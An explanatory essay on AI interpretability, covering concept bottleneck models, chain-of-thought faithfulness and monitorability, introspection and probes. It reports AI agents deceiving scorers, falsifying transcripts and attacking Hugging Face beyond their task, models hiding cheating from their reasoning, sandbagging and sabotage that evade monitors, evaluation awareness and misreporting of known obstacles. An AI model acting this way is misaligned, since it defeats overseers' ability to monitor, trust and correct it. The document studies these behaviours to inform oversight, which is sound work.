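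A third difficulty is that a readable model can have unreadable inputs. Suppose the bank adds a customer risk rating bought from another company, and the analyst's table now has a line for it with a contribution of +1.9. The line is accurate, but if the rating comes from a neural network, she can't tell why the customer received it.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

*Concept bottleneck models* try to make images and text readable by putting named concepts between the input and the decision. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, as two steps:

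input x → concept scores c → decision y.

A neural network first identifies the concepts present in the input. The second step, which uses those concepts to make the decision, can be a weighted sum, so an operator can read it like a scorecard. To train the model, developers need examples labelled with the concepts present and the right decision, and they penalise errors in both.

Suppose a network reads the message attached to a payment and scores three concepts from 0 to 1. A vague purpose gets 0.9, pressure to pay quickly 0.7, and mention of a contract 0.1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, the total is 0.45 + 0.28 − 0.06 = 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the system raises an alert. If the analyst notices that the message refers to a contract by an abbreviation the network missed, she can change that score to 1, which lowers the total to 0.13. None of the post-hoc methods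 lets her correct a decision this way.

The weighted sum is readable, but a neural network produces the concept scores, so they are opaque, like the bought-in risk rating. A score may also carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call *leakage*. Training rewards correct decisions as well as correct concepts, so if some other fact helps predict the decision, the network can encode it in small differences between scores.

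In the payments example, the network might give a vague message 0.6 for "vague purpose" if its English is fluent and 0.9 if it isn't. With the other scores unchanged, the totals are 0.52 and 0.67, so only the second message sets off an alert. In both cases the screen attributes most of the score to "vague purpose". The arithmetic is correct and the messages really are vague, but the customer's English determined which one set off the alert. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. They point out that the numbers can still correctly predict the effect of changing the concept's value, so testing the numbers alone won't reveal that the concept's name is incomplete.

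Leakage also makes the analyst's corrections less reliable. If she lowers a "vague purpose" score from 0.9 to 0.6 because she thinks it is too high, the decision layer may respond as if the English were fluent. The bank could reduce the problem by rounding each score to 0 or 1, so that the two messages score the same. But rounding would also discard uncertainty, since a slightly vague message would count as much as a completely vague one.

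### Converting a trained model

Labelling concepts by hand is slow, and the labels may not match what a model needs for its task. In March 2026, MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* described a way to extract concepts from a vision model that has already been trained. The method, from lead author Antonio De Santis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's activations into recurring patterns. A language model that can process images then names the patterns in plain language. The converted model must use these concepts to make its predictions, with at most five for each, according to a summary on daily.dev.

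The researchers tested it on identifying bird species and skin lesions. It was more accurate than existing concept bottleneck models and gave better explanations, but it was less accurate than models without a bottleneck. A dermatologist would therefore face the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin disputes for tabular data. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, a person decides what a concept means before training. Here the names come later, so although the pattern is in the decision path, its name is a post-hoc description that could be wrong.

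Researchers at MIT and Motional, which develops self-driving taxis, made a similar conversion for cars with their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026. A self-driving car's planner is the neural network that decides where the car goes next. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner and turns its internal numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled scenes. The last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose the car's path, so the concepts that explain the decision are also used to make it.

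This makes the explanation faithful to the planner with CW-Net inside it. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's driving, and *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1%. But similar driving doesn't prove that the two planners act for similar reasons. If a company used CW-Net to investigate the original planner and then removed CW-Net, the concepts would be evidence from a close copy of the planner in use.

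Tomov, who works at Motional, describes a test in which the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". There was no vehicle, but the concept correctly showed what the planner was responding to, and the researchers could use it to fix the fault.

In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had reacted to the cyclist. The display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking system stopped the car. CW-Net explained the planner accurately, but the braking system was outside the planner, so the team needed further analysis to find out why the car had stopped.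 An operator who asks why a whole system did something may need an explanation of several components.

Tomov says the planner in these tests was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps. The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the validation results include errors in classifying concepts. It also notes that the project's page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. MIT and Motional ran the published tests, and no outside group appears to have repeated them.

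### A language model with a bottleneck

The start-up Guide Labs trained its language model, Steerling-8B, with a concept bottleneck from the beginning and released it in February 2026. In June the company launched Clarity, a platform that runs a version of the model trained to follow instructions. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes the platform as a research preview open by invitation.

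A language model produces text by giving a score to every possible token, meaning a word or part of a word. In Steerling, the score ℓ of a token y is a sum:

ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y).

Each φ is one concept's contribution to the score, and the residual ρ is the part that no concept accounts for. The model calculates the score from these terms, so the concept explanation is in the decision path, as Guide Labs claims.

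In its launch post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs also promises to trace every token to the input and the training data. To find which input words mattered, the software replaces a word with a blank and measures how the score changes. Like other deletion methods, this takes an extra run of the model. But Steerling was trained to fill in blanks, so the altered text resembles what it saw in training, which avoids the problem Hooker and colleagues found with deleted pixels. For the training data, the software retrieves passages that the model represents as similar to its output. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that these passages influenced the output, so an operator would be wrong to treat them as the source of an answer.

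The model uses more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to a formal tone. Guide Labs created them by having another language model tag 44 million passages of text, which produced about 500 million tags, and then grouping the tags. When Madsen and colleagues checked the labels, they counted one as correct if the concept was at least minimally present in the passage, because they wanted to miss as little as possible. They studied separately whether people recognise the concepts. A label that is only minimally true could still mislead someone who wants to know the passage's main point.

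They also penalise leakage during training, along with any tendency for the residual to dominate the sum. They acknowledge that if the residual made up most of the sum, it would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They report that larger versions of the model route more of each prediction through concepts. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model, because a network of about eight billion parameters still computes the concept scores. A Clarity user can therefore see that "medication safety" raised a word's score, but not how the network found medication safety in the text.

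Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect on performance, since the models also differ in how much training they had. In smaller experiments with and without the concept module, Guide Labs found that the module reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale.

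A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Because the score is a sum of terms, changing a concept's term does change the score, which answers part of the objection. An outside group has tested whether changing the term also changes an answer in the way the concept's name suggests.

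Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent attention. Of 132 hazardous cases written by one doctor, the model detected 47 and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. Their best setting, which oddly switched the hazard concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Changing the concepts seems to have had mostly the same effect as making the model answer again at random. If it had done that for every case, detecting 36% of hazards as before, it would have corrected about 31 misses and lost about 30 detections.

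Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing, partly because 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is still about 27 at a time, and a short description of a patient may not involve many more. They also describe the concepts as medical, although Guide Labs' collection covers law, philosophy, computer code and much else. They used keywords to decide whether an answer had recognised a hazard, and they admit that this method can miss correct answers.

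The study predates Clarity and covers one task, but it gives a hospital good reason not to rely on staff to correct Steerling's answers by editing its concepts. It didn't test whether the contributions shown for each word are named correctly, and no outside group appears to have done so yet.

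## Reasons a language model gives for itself

A language model can put reasons for its output into words, which a risk score or a decision tree can't. Suppose the bank gives its payments analyst an assistant, built on a language model, that reads the customer's file, the invoices and colleagues' notes, and recommends whether she should confirm or dismiss the alert. She may then have two texts to read. One is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The other is the model's reply if she asks afterwards why it made that recommendation.

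### How a model produces each text

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the network passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers and scores every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model writes its chain of thought in the same way. That text then becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can influence the answer, and often does. But a fact in the file can also influence the answer through the network's activations without appearing in the reasoning.

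Training doesn't prevent a model from giving an incomplete account of how it reached an answer. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training favours reasoning that leads to good answers, whether or not it fully accounts for them. Scoring the reasoning as well can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

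An explanation the analyst requests after a recommendation is post-hoc, so it can't have influenced that recommendation. The model generates the explanation from the conversation, including its own recommendation. Its training data contains many reasons for dismissing an alert, so it could write a plausible one even for a recommendation that somebody else had pasted in. While writing, the network can use the activations it computed for the earlier text, which makes an accurate report possible. But ordinary training doesn't check such reports against the computation, and researchers who examined the internal computation of one model found that it described the addition method taught in school while using a different one.

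The analyst may not be able to read the chain of thought itself, only a summary, which can leave out the one sentence that mattered without the analyst noticing. Since 2024 OpenAI has generally shown users a summary of its models' reasoning, partly because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. Anthropic has the same worry, and according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it now prevents customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation to extract the reasoning.

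### Answers that follow a hint

Researchers can show that a model left a reason out of its explanation even if they don't know everything the model computed. They add a hint to a question, check whether the answer changes, and look for the hint in the model's written reasoning.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned biasing cues when explaining their answers. In one version, each question followed several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, these cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Only one of the 426 explanations reviewed for biased answers mentioned the cue.

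The other explanations gave reasons unrelated to which option the examples favoured. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". This is plausible, because the eighteen is the edge of the penalty area. When the examples favoured the option "implausible", a model wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in another sport.

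Those models are long out of date, and developers had not trained them to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. They counted only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. For the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to a lack of space.

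In a second experiment, the Anthropic team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

This kind of omission could easily mislead the analyst. Suppose a colleague has written "looks fine to me" in the file, and the assistant recommends dismissing the alert partly because of that note, but its chain of thought discusses only the invoices. The analyst may think she has two independent opinions.

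However, looking for an explicit mention is a strict test. Zaman and Srivastava presented a paper in July 2026 showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test passed other measures of fidelity. If the colleague's note had said "ordinary trade payment", it might have led the assistant straight to the invoices. The note would then have affected the written reasoning, but a reader would have to know about the note to recognise its effect.

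### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Following a hint is easy, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Harder tasks may be impossible that way, because each run of the network has a fixed number of layers and can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. To carry out more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result, which becomes input for the next run.

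Suppose the assistant must calculate how much of a €48,000 payment remained after passing through twelve accounts, each of which kept a different share. Each balance depends on the one before. If the model can do at most four of these steps in a single run, it must write out at least two balances before the answer, one after the fourth account and one after the eighth. The analyst can check those balances against the bank's records. She also has good reason to think they were part of the computation, because the model could not have reached the answer without writing something like them.

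*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) relied on this argument to urge developers to preserve their ability to read the reasoning of AI agents. It called the opportunity "fragile". Gizmodo recalled this when OpenAI, where several of the paper's authors worked, released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harmful tasks that were too hard to do without written reasoning. The models could hide what they were doing only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated practice against the monitor.

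The argument applies only to steps that the model must write down to do the task. It has to write the balances, but not why it chose to trace this account. It can also copy a colleague's opinion or favour a customer with an English name without writing any steps. The written reasoning is therefore most reliable for long calculations and plans, and least reliable for simple influences, which are often what an operator most wants to know about.

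Models also have to write less as they improve. A new assistant that could manage six steps in a run would need only one written balance, and one that could manage twelve would need none. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that models solve more without written reasoning when they have a lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. (A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.) Developers have always tried to lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything. Some changes to the network's architecture also let models solve more without written reasoning.

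### Measuring what a reader can detect

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still contain what its reader needs. Researchers therefore often measure *monitorability*, which is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning and actions can predict or detect properties of its behaviour. For example, the bank doesn't need a full account of its assistant's recommendation to detect whether the assistant cited an invoice without opening it.

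In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI assembled 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three kinds. Some change the input, as the hint experiments do, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change made a difference. Some use problems that can be solved only in certain ways, so the testers know which method the model must have used. The rest check whether a monitor can recognise a property of the result, such as sabotaged code. The monitor is normally another language model, and its score is

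sensitivity × specificity,

where sensitivity is the share of problem cases it flags and specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. One that catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Most of the models were fairly monitorable, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning is far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. Guan and colleagues also found that developers can make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model does the task equally well but needs more computation in total.

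Monitorability could still disappear if models learned to control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tested for this with CoT-Control, which gives a model a problem along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. If a model can't avoid a harmless word in its reasoning, it probably can't hide a bad intention there either. In early 2026, models struggled to follow these instructions, which OpenAI took as good news. Guan and colleagues had also reported that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale developers were then using.

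More recent work is less encouraging. Pachocki and colleagues found that a model can gain more control over its reasoning through reinforcement learning or through training on text written by other models. They describe control over the reasoning and the ability to do without it as imperfect measures of monitorability, but from the combined results they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

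### Asking the model about its own state

Guan and colleagues also found that follow-up questions helped when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about those questions as well as the reply. So a requested explanation can contain evidence even if the reply isn't an accurate report. Whether a model can report accurately on its own internal state is a separate question, which Anthropic tested directly in 2025.

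In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) planted a known "thought" in a model and asked about it. To represent text in capitals, for example, he subtracted the network's activations for a sentence in ordinary type from those for the same sentence in capitals. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. The model had not yet written anything about loudness, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

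Opus 4.1, one of the two best models at recognising injected thoughts, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and injection strength. It almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one. If the injection was too weak, the model didn't detect it. Stronger injections than the best setting tended to make it write nonsense or keep returning to the concept.

Another experiment resembles an operator asking a model about a finished answer. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the activations for the text before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a false reason for it. The model's answer about the word therefore depended partly on its earlier activations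 as well as on the visible text, which is a primitive form of the access that accurate self-explanation would need.

Lindsey describes the ability as unreliable and dependent on context. A planted concept is also a single strong signal, while the assistant's recommendation may depend on dozens of weak ones. If the best models missed the planted concept four times out of five, the analyst can't assume that her assistant would notice the effect of her colleague's note. Newer models may be better at this, but the bank would need to test them.

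Self-reports can also omit problems the model knows about. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post about two models that OpenAI released in autumn 2026, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The analyst's assistant could, for example, write in a summary that it checked the company's history without mentioning that the register was offline.

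### A motive reconstructed from transcripts

Written reasoning proved useful after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, were taking a test of hacking skill. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a piece of secret data called a flag. In an early report, The Decoder cited OpenAI as saying that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions.

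OpenAI then invited outside investigators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers and a third on contract from the safety group Redwood Research, who spent six days in total at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

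The investigators' main records were over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts as a second main source, each with the actions and raw chain of thought of a single agent. Many of the agents most active on the board had been given tasks that a mistake had made impossible. Within hours, the group had found a way to work out the flags, so it had little use for stolen ones. But in their reasoning and messages, the agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They started large joint projects to deceive the scorer. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which grew out of one of these projects.

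As far as METR knows, the scorer made no such check. The agents were responding to something that existed only in their own reasoning and messages, so an investigator with just the test's code and a list of actions would have had little reason to think of it. Theft would probably have remained the best explanation. The chains of thought also showed that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

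The agents' conduct fits this account. They already had the flags but spent days on ways to make their success look legitimate, which would have been pointless if they had only needed answers. Many agents also expressed the same assumption independently, and others acted on it, so the conclusion is much stronger than one based on a single agent's reasoning.

METR calls its answers to the detailed questions preliminary and says that its records lack a small part of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long that the team left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. For example, the software that sorted messages had trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two. The investigators also made mistakes, such as taking "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project until they learned on their third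 visit that it was an agent's name.

The transcripts could also be false, because the agents expected the scorer to read them and looked for ways to falsify them. Some agents made the record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI could also redact the report, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

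In a post on X archived by The Code, a member of the team claims a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, such as whether the agents knew that people would not want what they were doing. The team member adds that the team had no strong reason to suspect the AI systems it used of sabotaging the investigation, and that this kind of work will probably get harder.

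The word "aggregate" is important for operators. Investigators with over a thousand transcripts can find a pattern even if some of the reasoning is incomplete or false, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The analyst has one chain of thought and perhaps ten minutes.

Other inquiries will have fewer records to compare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic studied one of these transcripts in depth and looked at the other eight. An independent report was published alongside the assessment, which is a useful check when a company investigates its own model.

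### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

METR investigated agents whose reasoning was still fairly open, but OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release in September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information there. Forkast gives scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, found that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths", so the difference isn't only that Astra writes less.

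When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide something. It also found no sign of *steganography*, or reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and says the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI adds that in other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

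The second qualification follows from the argument about the twelve accounts. A model that can't encode its reasoning still has to write something readable when a task is long, but this protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing. Forkast links Astra's lower legibility to recurrent depth, an architecture that lets the network repeat some of its layers before it writes a token, and so carry out more steps without writing them down. OpenAI denies that this explains most of the loss of legibility.

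The third qualification is harder to evaluate. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with over 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra may have received fewer partly because it writes less about what it is doing. OpenAI would need to compare the two models' actions directly to rule that out.

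According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes all these measurements less certain. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts in one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. A monitor that performs well in the test may therefore do worse, or better, on the reasoning that models write in real use.

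These figures count only suspicions that a model wrote down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic also looks for unwritten ones in Claude Mythos 5.2's activations. Anthropic found evidence in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changes as a result.

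One 2026 result suggests that reading a model's reasoning can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the worse result. The monitor may have accepted a fluent justification. The Institute also warns that models from the same family may miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily required the Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

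The monitor flagged 81% of violations when it was given only the actions, and 49% when it was also given the reasoning. Without the rate of false alarms, it isn't clear whether the monitor got worse overall. If it also wrongly flagged 45% of harmless records in the first case and 5% in the second, its scores on Guan and colleagues' measure would be 0.81 × 0.55 = 0.45 and 0.49 × 0.95 = 0.47. The reasoning would then have made the monitor flag fewer records, but it would be no worse by that measure. A bank might still prefer the monitor that is given only the actions, because a missed violation usually costs more than an unnecessary check.

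### Whether to rely on written reasoning

OpenAI still relies on chains of thought. It monitors all internal use of Astra and similar models, including their reasoning. Its chief scientist calls this monitoring a core part of the company's safety work, but says he is "deeply worried" by the trend. The best argument for continuing is that reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. If the assistant writes "the invoice is missing, but I'll say it matches", the analyst can reject the recommendation even if the text leaves out other things. Exame also cites experiments, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when given only the actions.

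The blogger thezvi expects that chain-of-thought monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, although he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. OpenAI says that Astra's results show the need for model audits that go beyond the chain of thought.

These positions are compatible if people treat the reasoning as testimony. A damaging statement is strong evidence, since a model has little reason to write a false one. An innocent account is weak evidence, because a model would often write the same thing whether or not it was true. That evidence gets weaker as models gain control over what they write. So it makes sense for the bank to use chains of thought to find alerts that need closer review, but not to clear alerts without that review.

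When an assistant recommends dismissing an alert, the analyst can check many of its stated reasons because they are about the world. If one reason is "the invoice matches the amount", the analyst can open the invoice. A true statement may help to justify dismissing the alert even if it had no effect on the recommendation. An explanation given on request can be useful in the same way, as a list of facts to verify.

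To find out what affected the recommendation, the bank can rerun the assistant from the same starting point with one fact changed. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose the assistant recommends dismissing the alert in 18 of 20 runs with the colleague's note in the file, and in 7 of 20 runs without it. The note clearly makes that recommendation more likely, whatever reasons about invoices appear in the chain of thought. But the analyst still can't be sure that the note caused the recommendation on her screen, because the assistant sometimes recommended dismissal without it.

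## Evidence from inside a neural network

An analyst can rerun the assistant and compare many runs, but has to justify the recommendation from one. The activations in that run are more direct evidence of what produced the recommendation. Anyone with the model's weights can recompute the activations behind every word by putting the finished text through the network again, even though the software picked each token partly at random. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of what these numbers represent and how the network uses them.

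A large model computes thousands of activations at each of dozens of layers for every token. Interpretability tools turn these activations into something readable, such as a score, a list of concepts, a diagram or a sentence. That interpretation may be wrong, so researchers also *intervene*. They change some activations, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes as it should if the interpretation is right.

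### Linear probes

A *linear probe* takes the activations at one layer and returns a score for one concept that somebody chose in advance. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its assistant relied on the colleague's "looks fine to me". Developers collect files with an approving note and files without one, run the model on both, and average the activations in each group. Real layers have thousands of units, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

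| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with an approving note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Average without one | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| The analyst's file | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.68 |

The difference between the two averages, v = (0.8, 0, 0.4), is the direction for "approving note". To score a set of activations, the software multiplies each number by the matching number in v and adds up the products. The analyst's file scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.68, which is closer to the average score for files with a note than for files without one.

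She already knew that the note was in the file. The score shows that the network represented the note, but not that the recommendation depended on it. To test this, developers can subtract 0.7v from the activations, which lowers the score to 0.12, the typical value for files without a note, and then run the later layers. Researchers call this *steering*. If the probability of the word "dismiss" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the direction contributed to this recommendation. That still doesn't fully explain the recommendation, because the assistant had a 40% chance of recommending dismissal even after the subtraction, and the note may also have influenced the reasoning it had already written.

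A large change to the activations can disrupt a network whatever the direction of the change, so testers need to compare steering with random changes of the same size. Basu and colleagues did this with Steerling's concepts, and the random changes had about as much effect. The direction may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. If colleagues mostly write approving notes for long-standing customers, the probe may have learned to detect those customers, and steering could still change the recommendation.

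Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post that surveys the field, calls probes "the dumbest possible technique" but also a workhorse. It adds that a probe is limited by the examples used to train it, and that a network may represent one concept in several directions. Developers can also make a probe unreliable by penalising a model whenever the probe's score is high, because training may just move the concept to another direction. Similarly, the model that OpenAI penalised for writing about cheating kept cheating without writing about it.

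Probes can detect things that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic built one to detect whether Claude Mythos represented its situation as a test, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the model did so between 8% and 17% of the time. An April 2026 paper, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed of Anthropic's interpretability posts, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they causally influence its outputs.

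### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only what someone chose to look for. If the assistant's recommendation depended on the customer's surname, a probe for approving notes would not reveal it. A *sparse autoencoder* takes the same activations and lists whichever concepts it finds active, with a strength for each.

Developers can't get such a list by reading single units, because one unit usually helps represent many concepts. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, units 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Activations of (1.0, 0.7, 0.3) are then the sum of 0.7 of "cat" and 0.3 of "chair", the only combination that fits. Real networks seem to represent far more concepts than a layer has units, so many combinations would fit, and developers train the autoencoder to prefer one with few concepts.

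The autoencoder is a small network with two steps. It turns the activations h into a long list of *features* f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training makes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible, where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The first part penalises lost information, and the second penalises long lists. Developers choose λ and the number of features, and the list they get depends on both choices.

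Features come without names, so researchers look at texts in which a feature is strongly active and label it, or have a language model do so. The analyst might then see "invoice 2.1, urgency 1.4, colleague's approval 0.9". This summary may be inaccurate. Astral Codex Ten reports that features which seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might also be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

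To test a feature, researchers suppress or strengthen it and let the network continue running. This doesn't always change the model's behaviour, since a network can detect something and make little use of it. A preliminary note in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* proposes that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.

Interpretability tools can also find patterns where there are none. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the software made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that their own field has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders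 and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. The bank could start by trying its probe on a copy of the network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps.

### Attribution graphs

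An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output token. It shows how active features combined to produce the output, which a list of those features doesn't show. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

They first trained a *replacement model* with 30 million features, which imitates the parts of the network that process information within each token. They did not replace the attention layers, which move information between tokens, but copied their behaviour from the original run. Wherever the replacement's numbers differed from the original's, they added the difference as an "error node". Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much the diagram is missing.

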